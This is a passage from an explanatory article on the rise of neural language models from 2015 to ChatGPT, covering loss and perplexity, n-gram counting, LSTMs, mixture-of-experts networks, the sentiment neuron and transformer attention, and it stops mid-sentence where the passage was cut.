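# The rise of neural language models, 2015 to ChatGPT: what drove it and how sudden it was

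## What a language model predicts and how its progress is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. In a neural language model, these probabilities are calculated by a neural network, a large formula full of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets by working through examples. For a long time, language models were components of other systems, such as speech recognisers, translation programs and phone keyboards, which used them to pick the likelier of several wordings. In 2015 a small neural model could imitate the look of Shakespeare's plays or of program code, though its sentences soon became incoherent. By late 2022 the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a web chatbot that would attempt almost any language task a user typed in.

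The basic training task barely changed between 2015 and 2022. Researchers trained networks to predict the next piece of text, then looked at what else the networks could do. Because the task stayed so similar, models from 2015 and 2022 can be compared on one scale, at least roughly.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts a token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015), a blog post published with free code, explains character prediction with the word "hello". The word yields four training examples: after "h" the right answer is "e", after "he" it is "l", after "hel" it is "l" again, and after "hell" it is "o". Because "l" is followed once by "l" and once by "o", the network needs some record of the earlier characters to get both right.

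Suppose a model that works in whole words gives "The" a probability of 1/16 as an opening word, "kettle" 1/1,024 after "The", "has" 1/8 after "The kettle", and "boiled" 1/8 after "The kettle has". The probability of the whole sentence "The kettle has boiled" is the product of these four numbers, a little under one in a million. Any text can be broken up this way, so a program that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every possible passage.

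Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows and changes the model's adjustable numbers to make that token slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. To write, the program draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per word

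The usual score is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true token. A lower loss is better. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The words in the kettle sentence have losses of 4, 10, 3 and 3 bits, for a total of 20 bits and an average of 5 bits per word. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report the loss in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so the same sentence has a loss of about 3.47 nats per word.

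Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of five bits per word gives a perplexity of 2 to the power 5, or 32, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words at each step. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary has a perplexity of exactly 10,000.

Because perplexity is exponential in bits per word, the same advance can look much larger in one score than in the other. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a large test corpus and a baseline model that predicts each word from smoothed counts of sequences of up to five words. The baseline's perplexity was 67.6. Three years later, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported a perplexity of 30.0 on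 the same test with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that led the field at the time. That is a 56% drop in perplexity, but only a 19% drop in bits per word, from about 6.1 to about 4.9. The 2013 paper had already reported a smaller gain of its own in both scores, a 35% reduction in perplexity and a 10% reduction in bits.

Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by one bit per word, whether perplexity falls from 200 to 100 or from 20 to 10. A chart of perplexity therefore tends to exaggerate early progress and understate late progress, and loss is the better measure for comparisons over many years. But text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model's loss would be above zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes a constant for this minimum in its formula for the loss, but such a constant is an estimate. If the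 minimum is high, a late gain of a tenth of a bit may be a good part of the improvement that was still possible.

### Parameters, training tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a model and its training. The parameter count, *N*, is the number of adjustable values in the network. The training token count, *D*, is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Training compute, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

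For the transformer, the network design that replaced the LSTM after 2017, a simple rule connects the three:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the 6 by counting operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, so each token requires about 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4*N*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The rule is less accurate for Gopher, a model from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. It gives about 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the true figure at 5.76 × 10²³. An error of that size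 matters little when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of thousands.

A model's parameter count, the figure newspapers quote, is by itself a poor guide to its performance. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Parameter counts are even less useful for comparing models of different designs. One of the 2013 models that Chelba and colleagues tested had 20 billion parameters, more than almost any transformer before GPT-3, because it stored a huge table of word sequences. Each prediction used only a tiny part of that table, so the model's parameter count isn't comparable to that of a model that uses every parameter on every token.

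Researchers usually plot loss against these quantities on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value (10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding to it. A straight line on such a log-log plot is a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided data and training time are not the limit. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, then reduce the loss to about 59% of its starting value. Progress along the line is therefore steady for each multiplication of resources, but each further gain takes far more resources than the last. On ordinary axes the same line would drop steeply and then level off. A sudden advance would appear on the log-log plot as a break, with points well below the line set by earlier models.

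### The test corpora

Researchers mainly used three bodies of text to measure progress in word-level models. Penn Treebank is the oldest and smallest, with about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the commonly used version, earlier researchers had put all the text in lower case, removed the punctuation, and replaced every number with "N" and every word outside the 10,000 most common with an "unknown" marker. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) objected to these changes in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* and built WikiText-103 from whole Wikipedia articles, keeping capitals, punctuation and rare words. The One Billion Word benchmark is larger still, but its sentences are in random order, so Chelba and colleagues warned that it cannot test whether a model uses context from earlier sentences.

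The same model can score very differently on each of the three. The last column below gives the perplexity of OpenAI's GPT-2, from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages and did not train it further on any of the three.

| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Words marked "unknown" | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 10,000 | 4.8% | 35.8 |
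| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 267,735 | 0.4% | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | 829 million | 793,471 | 0.3% | 42.2 |

GPT-2 beat the previous best results on Penn Treebank (46.5) and WikiText-103 (18.3) but fell far short of the best on One Billion Word (21.8). One likely reason is that the sentences in One Billion Word are shuffled, which removes the long context that a transformer can exploit. Whether GPT-2 was a step forward therefore depended on the corpus, and there is no fixed way to convert scores on one corpus into scores on another. Vocabulary size also complicates comparisons. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) points out that a larger vocabulary artificially raises perplexity, because the model has to divide its probability among more words.

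Later models are also harder to compare with earlier ones because they predict pieces of words, called tokens. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. A model with a loss of 3 nats per token on that text has a perplexity of 20 per token, or about 69 per word. If a per-token figure from 2020 is compared with a per-word figure from 2016, the apparent improvement is therefore mostly due to the change of unit. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the standard fix, which is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the number of words or bytes (a byte is about one character of English).

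Bits per byte is not quite neutral either. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated it for models that had learned nothing and so should have scored the same. On English web text, those with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scored best. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared trained versions of one network that differed mainly in how they split text into tokens. On four benchmarks, the correlation between a version's bits per byte and its score on the same benchmark ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a reliable measure would have come close to −1. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models with different tokens. It is a much weaker argument against loss curves in general, because the comparison hardly varied model size or the amount of data, which account for most of the improvement between 2015 and 2022. The safest comparisons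 use one tokenizer and one test set, as those of Kaplan and colleagues do.

The older benchmarks also don't cover the whole period. GPT-3's training data contained the Wikipedia-based corpora and a large part of One Billion Word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, therefore reports only Penn Treebank of these benchmarks, with a perplexity of 20.5 against GPT-2's 35.8. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) still assembled a long series, using the logarithm of perplexity for 231 models on Penn Treebank and two WikiText corpora. They describe the data as noisy, and checked that their main results held under changes in how models split up the text.

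### The systems

The table lists the main systems by year, with the size of the largest version of each.

| Year | System | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Karpathy's character networks | 3.5 to 10 million |
| 2016 | Google's LSTM for One Billion Word | 1.04 billion |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion |
| 2020 | Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion |
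| 2021 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion |
| 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| 2022 | LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion |
| 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion |
| 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | not published |

The 2016 entry's parameter count makes it look closer to GPT-2 than it was, because Jozefowicz and colleagues report that 820 million of its 1.04 billion parameters were in the final layer, which holds a separate set of numbers for each of nearly 800,000 words. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said only that it had started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further on conversations and human ratings.

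### Four curves

Whether all this was sudden depends on what one plots, and there are at least four candidates.

One question is whether resources (parameters, data and compute) jumped or grew at a steady rate. The parameter count of OpenAI's largest model grew more than a hundredfold between February 2019 and May 2020. Over the next two years, the parameter count of the largest model in the table only tripled, although training PaLM took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3.

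A large increase in training compute need not produce a sudden improvement in prediction. On OpenAI's own plots, GPT-3's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was almost exactly what the trend from much smaller models predicted.

Task scores differ from the loss because answers are marked right or wrong, regardless of how close the model came. They also depend on how the tester presents the question. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, OpenAI put several worked examples before the question. This lowered its smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%. A chart of the best LAMBADA scores shows a jump at GPT-3 that does not appear in the loss.

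Finally, public use need not follow any of the other three. The model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, but for most of that year hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it. The public could use the chatbot from 30 November, and *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), a HISTORY.com article, credits it with the fastest growth of any technology product up to then.

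## Recurrent language models, 2015 to 2017

Before the transformer, researchers built language models mainly by either counting phrases in an enormous body of text or training a recurrent neural network on a much smaller one. In 2015 Google Translate still relied on counting. By 2017 recurrent networks had become the dominant method in translation and had the best scores on the standard prediction tests, though a very small network could still score worse than a model based on counts.

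### Counting phrases at web scale

An n-gram model is a table of word sequences and their counts, where *n* is the length of the longest sequence. To predict the word after "the kettle has", a 4-gram model looks up how often that phrase occurs in its training text and how often each word follows it. If the phrase occurs 200 times and "boiled" comes next in 50 of them, "boiled" gets a probability of 0.25. Training is counting, so it is easy to split across many machines.

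Raw counts give a probability of zero to any phrase that never occurred in the corpus. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ different five-word sequences, and any real corpus lacks nearly all of them, including many sensible ones. Since the probability of a sentence is a product, a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced a remedy that needed little computation, which they named Stupid Backoff. When a program cannot find the full phrase, it drops the first word, looks up the shorter phrase and multiplies the result by a penalty, as they explain in a patent application for the system. The method was simple enough to run at a size nobody had tried before, and the Google team trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion word sequences. Thirteen years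 later, GPT-3 was trained on less than a sixth as much text, so the large transformers were not new in how much text they used.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) dates the first era of large language models to a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google. Och showed a chart of translation accuracy against the amount of training text, up to more than a trillion words. Each doubling of the text added about the same amount to the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. One of the paper's four authors was in the room and remembers established academics fearing for their grant applications and doctoral students for their dissertations.

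Google had lost its lead by 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware clearly won the annual comparison of systems that translate into English, helped by an efficient program for building n-gram models. Neural translation systems then replaced the whole approach. They swept the annual competitions within two years, and in 2016 Google announced that it had switched to them. Saphra and colleagues conclude that progress is smooth while a field scales up one method and abrupt when a new method makes better use of new hardware, in this case graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The history of translation supports both points. The parallel with ChatGPT is looser, because an n-gram model was a component that helped a translation program choose between wordings, and users could not ask it to do anything else.

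*Infini-gram* (Liu and Min, 2024) took counting further than it had gone in 2007 by removing the limit on phrase length. For each prediction, the program finds the longest run of immediately preceding words that also occurs in 5 trillion tokens of text, and checks what followed it there. Its top guess was right 47% of the time, so a large part of predicting text can be done by finding where the same words were written before.

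### How an LSTM carries a state through text

A recurrent network has no table of phrases. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, a list of numbers called the state. In the simplest version, which Karpathy writes out in a few lines of code, each step mixes the old state *h* with the new token *x*:

*h*(new) = tanh(*W* · *h*(old) + *U* · *x*)

Here *W* and *U* are grids of parameters that stay the same at every step, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Another grid turns the new state into a score for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

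This simple network rewrites its entire state at every step, so traces of earlier words fade quickly. The LSTM, a design from 1997, adds a second list of numbers, the cells, and protects them with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each token from the token itself and the previous state. Each cell goes through three operations:

1. The forget gate *f* multiplies the cell's old value, so 1 keeps it and 0 erases it.
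2. The input gate *i* multiplies a newly calculated value *g*, and the network adds the result to the cell: *c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*.
3. The output gate *o* controls how much of the cell enters the state used for the next prediction: *h*(new) = *o* × tanh(*c*(new)).

Karpathy found a cell in one of his networks that was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. A cell can do this by using its gates. At an opening quotation mark, the input gate opens and the cell's value goes to about 1. For the letters that follow, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value passes along almost unchanged. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops and the value disappears. The network learned to do this in training, without being programmed to, because tracking open quotations helped it predict the closing marks. Karpathy judged that he could interpret about 5%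 of the cells.

Small differences in the forget gate have a large effect over many steps. A forget gate of 0.99 leaves about 37% of a value after 100 steps, while one of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%.

During training, the software processes a segment of text, compares each prediction with the true next token, and passes corrections back through the same chain, from later steps to earlier ones. It has to hold the intermediate results for the whole segment in memory, so researchers kept segments short. Karpathy used 100 characters for one of his networks, and Jozefowicz and colleagues used 20 words. In the 20-word case, the state carried over from one segment to the next but the corrections did not, so the network was never directly trained to use a word from more than 20 words back.

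### Karpathy's character networks

Karpathy trained each of his LSTMs on a single text file for a few hours or days. The output shows what a network with at most about 10 million parameters could learn from characters alone.

| Training text | Size | Right in the output | Wrong in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Graham's essays on startups | 1 MB | Most spelling and punctuation, note markers | Sentences that mean nothing |
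| Shakespeare | 4.4 MB | Speakers' names, the layout of verse | Speeches with no thread |
| Wikipedia | 96 MB | Headings, links, correctly nested tags | Invented names, dates and web addresses |
| A book on algebraic geometry | 16 MB | Typesetting code that almost ran | A proof that ended as a lemma |
| Source code from the Linux project | 474 MB | Brackets, indentation, comments | Undefined variables, values returned where none belonged |

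The essay network produced the line "a company is a meeting to think to investors", which sounds like startup advice but means nothing. The code network could reproduce a standard software licence character by character and then begin a plausible new file. When Karpathy set the essay network to choose only the most probable characters, it repeated one phrase about startups endlessly.

He also sampled text from a network at intervals while it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 updates the output was a jumble of letters with spaces in it. Quotation marks and full stops appeared by update 300, short common words by update 500, and longer words, names and mostly correct spelling by update 2,000. Themes that span several words appeared much later. This order makes sense because training reduces prediction errors, and poor spelling makes the prediction worse at nearly every character, whereas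 losing track of the subject does so only occasionally.

Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, recalls that Karpathy's post went viral and reached programmers well outside AI laboratories. The post was an entertaining demonstration, but it included no measurements that readers could compare with those of other systems.

### Google's LSTM and the effect of size

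In 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues tested recurrent language models on the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of news sentences that they described as medium-sized for counting models and very large for neural ones. Chelba and colleagues had achieved the previous best perplexity for a single model, 51.3, by combining a recurrent network with a table of word sequences and training both for ten days on 24 ordinary processors.

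The Google team used 32 Nvidia Tesla K40 GPUs. One of their smaller LSTMs beat the old record after two hours. The best network took about five days to reach a perplexity of 35, ten days to reach 32.5, and three weeks to reach 30.0.

They trained LSTMs of several sizes and summarized the result as "size matters". The table gives each model's perplexity, and the bits per word are calculated from the perplexities. The parameter counts for the LSTM layers alone come from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*.

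| LSTM layers | Parameters in those layers | Parameters in total | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 512 units | 2.4 million | 0.82 billion | 54.1 | 5.76 |
| One, 1,024 units | 4.7 million | 0.82 billion | 48.2 | 5.59 |
| One, 2,048 units | 9.4 million | 0.83 billion | 43.7 | 5.45 |
| Two, 8,192 units each | 151 million | 1.8 billion | 30.6 | 4.94 |

The total parameter count hardly changes over the first three rows, because the parameters stored for each word in the vocabulary far outnumber the rest. The LSTM layers account for the improvement. The first doubling of their parameters lowers the loss by 2.9% and the second by 2.5%. The last step is a sixteenfold increase, or four doublings, and lowers the loss by about 2.4% per doubling. Four networks with somewhat different training settings are weak evidence, but the results already resemble the power laws that researchers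 later fitted to LSTMs and transformers, and they show no sign of a threshold.

Large networks also needed dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it cannot simply memorise the text. A single-layer network with 8,192 units scored 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it. The final improvement, from 30.6 to 30.0, came from a component that builds each input word from its spelling. This component also reduced the total number of parameters.

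Averaging several models lowered the perplexity to 23.7, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier combination. The LSTM beat the 5-gram model on both common and rare words, with the largest lead on rare words. Adding the best counting model to the average lowered the perplexity by only 1.2 points, whereas earlier recurrent networks had generally needed to be combined with a counting model to do well.

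The samples are far better than Karpathy's. Most are grammatical sentences that could pass for news at a glance, such as "Check back for updates on this breaking news story", but their content is less plausible. In one sentence 800 people gather "at Hever Castle on Long Beach", and another includes the claim that "coffee and cacao products can do no harm on the body". The team left out short and offensive sentences but otherwise did not pick the examples by hand.

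### More parameters for the same computation

A bigger network normally needs more computation for each word. Shazeer and colleagues, also at Google, avoided this with a mixture of experts. They put many small networks, called experts, between two LSTM layers. Each expert had about a million parameters. For each word, a gating network scores the experts and selects the four with the highest scores. The model computes only those four experts' outputs and adds them together, weighted by score.

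The design is unstable because an expert that the gate selects often early on gets more training, improves, and is then selected even more often, until the gate sends every word to the same few experts. To prevent this, the team added a penalty to the loss for uneven use of the experts. On One Billion Word, a network with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24% lower than an ordinary network that used the same computation per word. After ten passes through the text, a version that used more computation reached a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 34.7 for the best LSTM of 2016 at the same point.

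The team then trained networks on 100 billion words of Google News. They used 32 K40 GPUs for most of the networks, and 64 and 128 for the two largest. All the neural models below do a similar amount of computation per word.

| Model | Total parameters | Perplexity after 10 billion words | Perplexity after 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram counts | 76 billion | 67.1 | 45.3 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.1 billion | 54.5 | 47.0 |
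| 32 experts | 0.1 billion | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| 1,024 experts | 1.2 billion | 40.3 | 32.7 |
| 65,536 experts | 68.9 billion | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| 131,072 experts | 137.7 billion | 39.8 | 29.2 |

Ten times more text reduced the 5-gram model's perplexity by 32% but the plain LSTM's by only 14%. On the larger corpus, the 5-gram model did better than the LSTM, though it had the advantage of 130 billion words. Its table of counts grows with the text, while a network of fixed size has limited capacity. The largest mixture-of-experts models had enough capacity to use the extra text, and their lead over the small networks widened as the text increased. Readers could see from these results in 2017 that model size and data had to grow together.

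The team said it aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Its largest network came close to GPT-3's parameter count three years before GPT-3 appeared. But the network did fewer than 10 million multiplications per word outside its final layer, while GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every token. Its perplexity was slightly worse than that of the network half its size. The team thought this might be because each expert was active too rarely.

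### The sentiment neuron

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned anything useful for other tasks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever tested this at OpenAI in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units, with roughly 80 million parameters, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which totaled 38 billion bytes. One pass through the data took about a month on four GPUs, and the final loss was 1.12 bits per byte.

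The researchers then froze the network, ran sentences from film reviews through it, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell praise from criticism using only the network's internal values. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models built for the task. With a few hundred labelled sentences, the classifier beat every earlier result, and with about a dozen it matched some of the older systems.

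Most of the information about sentiment was in a single unit. Classifying IMDB film reviews by that unit's value alone was 92.3% accurate, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated text, the reviews came out mostly favourable or mostly hostile. The network was trained only to predict text, without sentiment labels. Whether a reviewer is pleased affects which words come next, so tracking sentiment would have helped it make those predictions.

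The network also had clear limits. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended at 95.2%, slightly below the 95.6% of a linear classifier that counted phrases. It did clearly worse than earlier methods at judging whether two sentences from descriptions of pictures and videos had related meanings. Radford and colleagues attributed much of this to the training text, which contained only product reviews. Training on broader text was an obvious next step, but their experiment could not show that it would be enough.

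### Why the networks stayed small

Training the best LSTM of 2016 took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. This estimate is based on three weeks of training on 32 GPUs at the processing speed that Shazeer and colleagues list for the model.

Part of the reason is that an LSTM must finish the ninth word before it starts on the tenth, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. Researchers kept their GPUs busy by processing many texts in parallel. Jozefowicz and colleagues used 128 at a time. Shazeer and colleagues placed their experts between the LSTM layers so that they could process all the positions of a text in one batch. They suspected that experts inside the recurrent step would work better, but those experts would have had to process one word at a time. The transformer removed the need to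 go word by word by relying on attention, which connects all the positions directly.

GPU memory also limited the size of recurrent models. Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their best models were the largest that would fit on a GPU. A network needed a larger state to remember more, and Karpathy pointed out that doubling the state's length quadruples the computation at each step.

Research habits also helped keep most models small. Many groups tested their ideas on the small Penn Treebank. A large network trained on so little text memorises the examples and then predicts new text badly, so the best scores usually went to whoever best prevented this. Jozefowicz and colleagues complained that many ideas which worked on small datasets failed on larger ones, and Radford and colleagues gave the same reason for leaving the small benchmarks. Researchers who tested on a million words had little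 reason to try models with a hundred times more parameters. Hardware can't fully explain why most models were so small, since Google was able to train a mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters in 2017.

### Early signs of later abilities

Recurrent networks could already do some of what large transformers later did. By 2016 they produced fluent sentences and had a little factual knowledge. Jozefowicz and colleagues mention networks trained on film subtitles that gave basic answers about the colours of objects and facts about people. The sentiment neuron showed that training on prediction alone can produce features useful for another task, which may then need only a handful of labelled examples. Karpathy noticed that larger and better networks made fewer long-range mistakes, such as the proof that ended as a lemma.

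Few-shot prompting did not appear in these experiments, but nobody tested for it by putting worked examples or an instruction into the network's input to see whether it would continue the task. Radford and colleagues needed few examples, but they used them to train a separate classifier. The best word-level models would have been poor candidates anyway. They were trained on news sentences in random order, and the corrections reached back only 20 words, so training did almost nothing to reward using one passage to work out what to do in the next. Their failure to show the ability is therefore weak evidence about what a recurrent network could have done with long, connected text and far more compute.

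## Why the transformer scaled better than recurrent networks

A recurrent network records a text in a fixed-size state, which it updates one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, 2017) replaced this design with the transformer, which has no recurrence and is built around an operation called attention. Each token in a transformer has its own list of numbers, and attention combines these lists directly, however far apart the tokens are. Translation systems already used attention, but as an addition to recurrent networks.

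### Attention in a four-word sentence

In the earlier example, "The kettle has boiled", the transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and adds a second vector that encodes the word's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. An attention layer then multiplies each sum by three grids of parameters, which gives every word a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents.

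Suppose the model has to predict the word after "The kettle has". At the position of "has", the layer goes through five steps. The numbers are invented.

1. It multiplies the query of "has" by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The totals are 0 for "The", 4 for "kettle", 2 for "has" and 6 for "boiled". A high total means a good match.
2. It divides each total by the square root of the key's length. With keys of four numbers the divisor is 2, and the scores become 0, 2, 1 and 3.
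3. The causal mask replaces the score of every later word with minus infinity. Here that removes "boiled", which is the answer the model is supposed to predict.
4. The softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights add up to 1. They come to 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.
5. The layer multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Two-thirds of the resulting vector comes from "kettle", the most useful word for guessing "boiled". In matrix form, the calculation without the mask is:

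Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of a key. One matrix multiplication produces the scores for every pair of words, so the layer calculates all four rows of weights below at the same time.

| Position | The | kettle | has | boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kettle | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
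| has | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |
| boiled | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The division in step 2 matters for training. Without it, long keys tend to produce large totals, and the softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the training corrections tiny.

Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The standard 2017 model had eight heads, and a version with only one scored 0.9 BLEU points lower on translation. After the attention step, a small ordinary network processes each position separately. The 2017 model used six layers to read the source sentence and another six to write the translation. Language models such as GPT-3 keep only the writing half, with its causal mask.

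### Steps in sequence and distance between words

Transformers and recurrent networks differ most in how many steps must run in sequence and how far a signal must travel between distant words. In this comparison, *n* is the number of words in the text and *d* is the length of each word's vector.

| | Recurrent layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in sequence | grows with *n* | does not depend on *n* |
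| Longest path between two words | grows with *n* | does not depend on *n* |
| Operations, roughly | *n* × *d*² | *n*² × *d* |

A transformer layer can process every word of a passage at once during training and when reading a prompt, because the whole text is already available. When a transformer generates text, it still has to produce one word at a time.

The number of steps between two words in a network affects what the network can learn. In a recurrent network, information about the first word of a passage must persist through 99 updates of the state to influence the prediction after the hundredth word, and the training correction must pass back through the same 99 updates. Attention links the two words in one step.

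The drawback of attention is that it compares every word with every other word. With vectors of 512 numbers and a sentence of 50 words, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. At 512 words the two need the same number, and beyond that attention needs more.

### Translation scores and training cost in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks, English to German and English to French. The table gives BLEU scores and training compute in FLOP.

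| System | German | French | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with a mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier combination of models | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
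| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, and the big one for three and a half days. In English-to-German translation, the base model beat every earlier system with about a seventh of the compute of Google's LSTM. The big model used about as much compute as that LSTM and scored nearly four BLEU points higher. In English-to-French, the base model scored below the older systems, but the big one beat them with less than a fifth of their compute. The big model's French score is 41.8 in the paper's results table but 41.0 in one passage of the text.

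Parallel training cannot be the whole explanation. A convolutional network calculates each position from a window of neighbouring words, so it can also process all the words in a training sentence at once. But the base transformer beat it by two BLEU points on English-to-German translation with a third of the training compute. Unlike the transformer, a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant words.

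The compute figures are imprecise because the team multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed per GPU, which counts time when a chip was partly idle as compute. A low figure may mean that a network learned more from each operation or that it kept the hardware busier. To distinguish between the two, the same researchers would have to train both designs on the same data.

### LSTMs and transformers on the same data

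Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. This suggests that memory limited the LSTMs more than training speed did. Their fixed-size state is enough at the start of a passage, when there is little to remember, but a network that had simply trained too little should do worse there too.

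In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) made a similar comparison at Amazon with sound instead of text. They trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next moments of a recording from what came before. The fitted curves for both designs approach the same minimum loss, but each doubling of compute removed 10.9% of the loss above that minimum for LSTMs and 12.7% for transformers. At these rates, halving the loss above the minimum takes about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer.

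Droppo and Elibol counted arithmetic operations instead of hours, so idle chips cannot explain the transformer's advantage at larger sizes. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so anyone choosing a design from small experiments alone would have picked the one that did worse at scale.

Speech is only indirect evidence about text, and several other studies have found that changing the architecture barely affects the slope. But for text, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap that widens with compute, and extrapolates it to about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets.

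### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

All these comparisons used ordinary LSTMs. Since then, researchers have redesigned recurrent networks for parallel chips, and the results are much closer.

An LSTM has to go step by step because each new state depends on the old one through gates and a tanh function. Many newer networks use a linear update instead:

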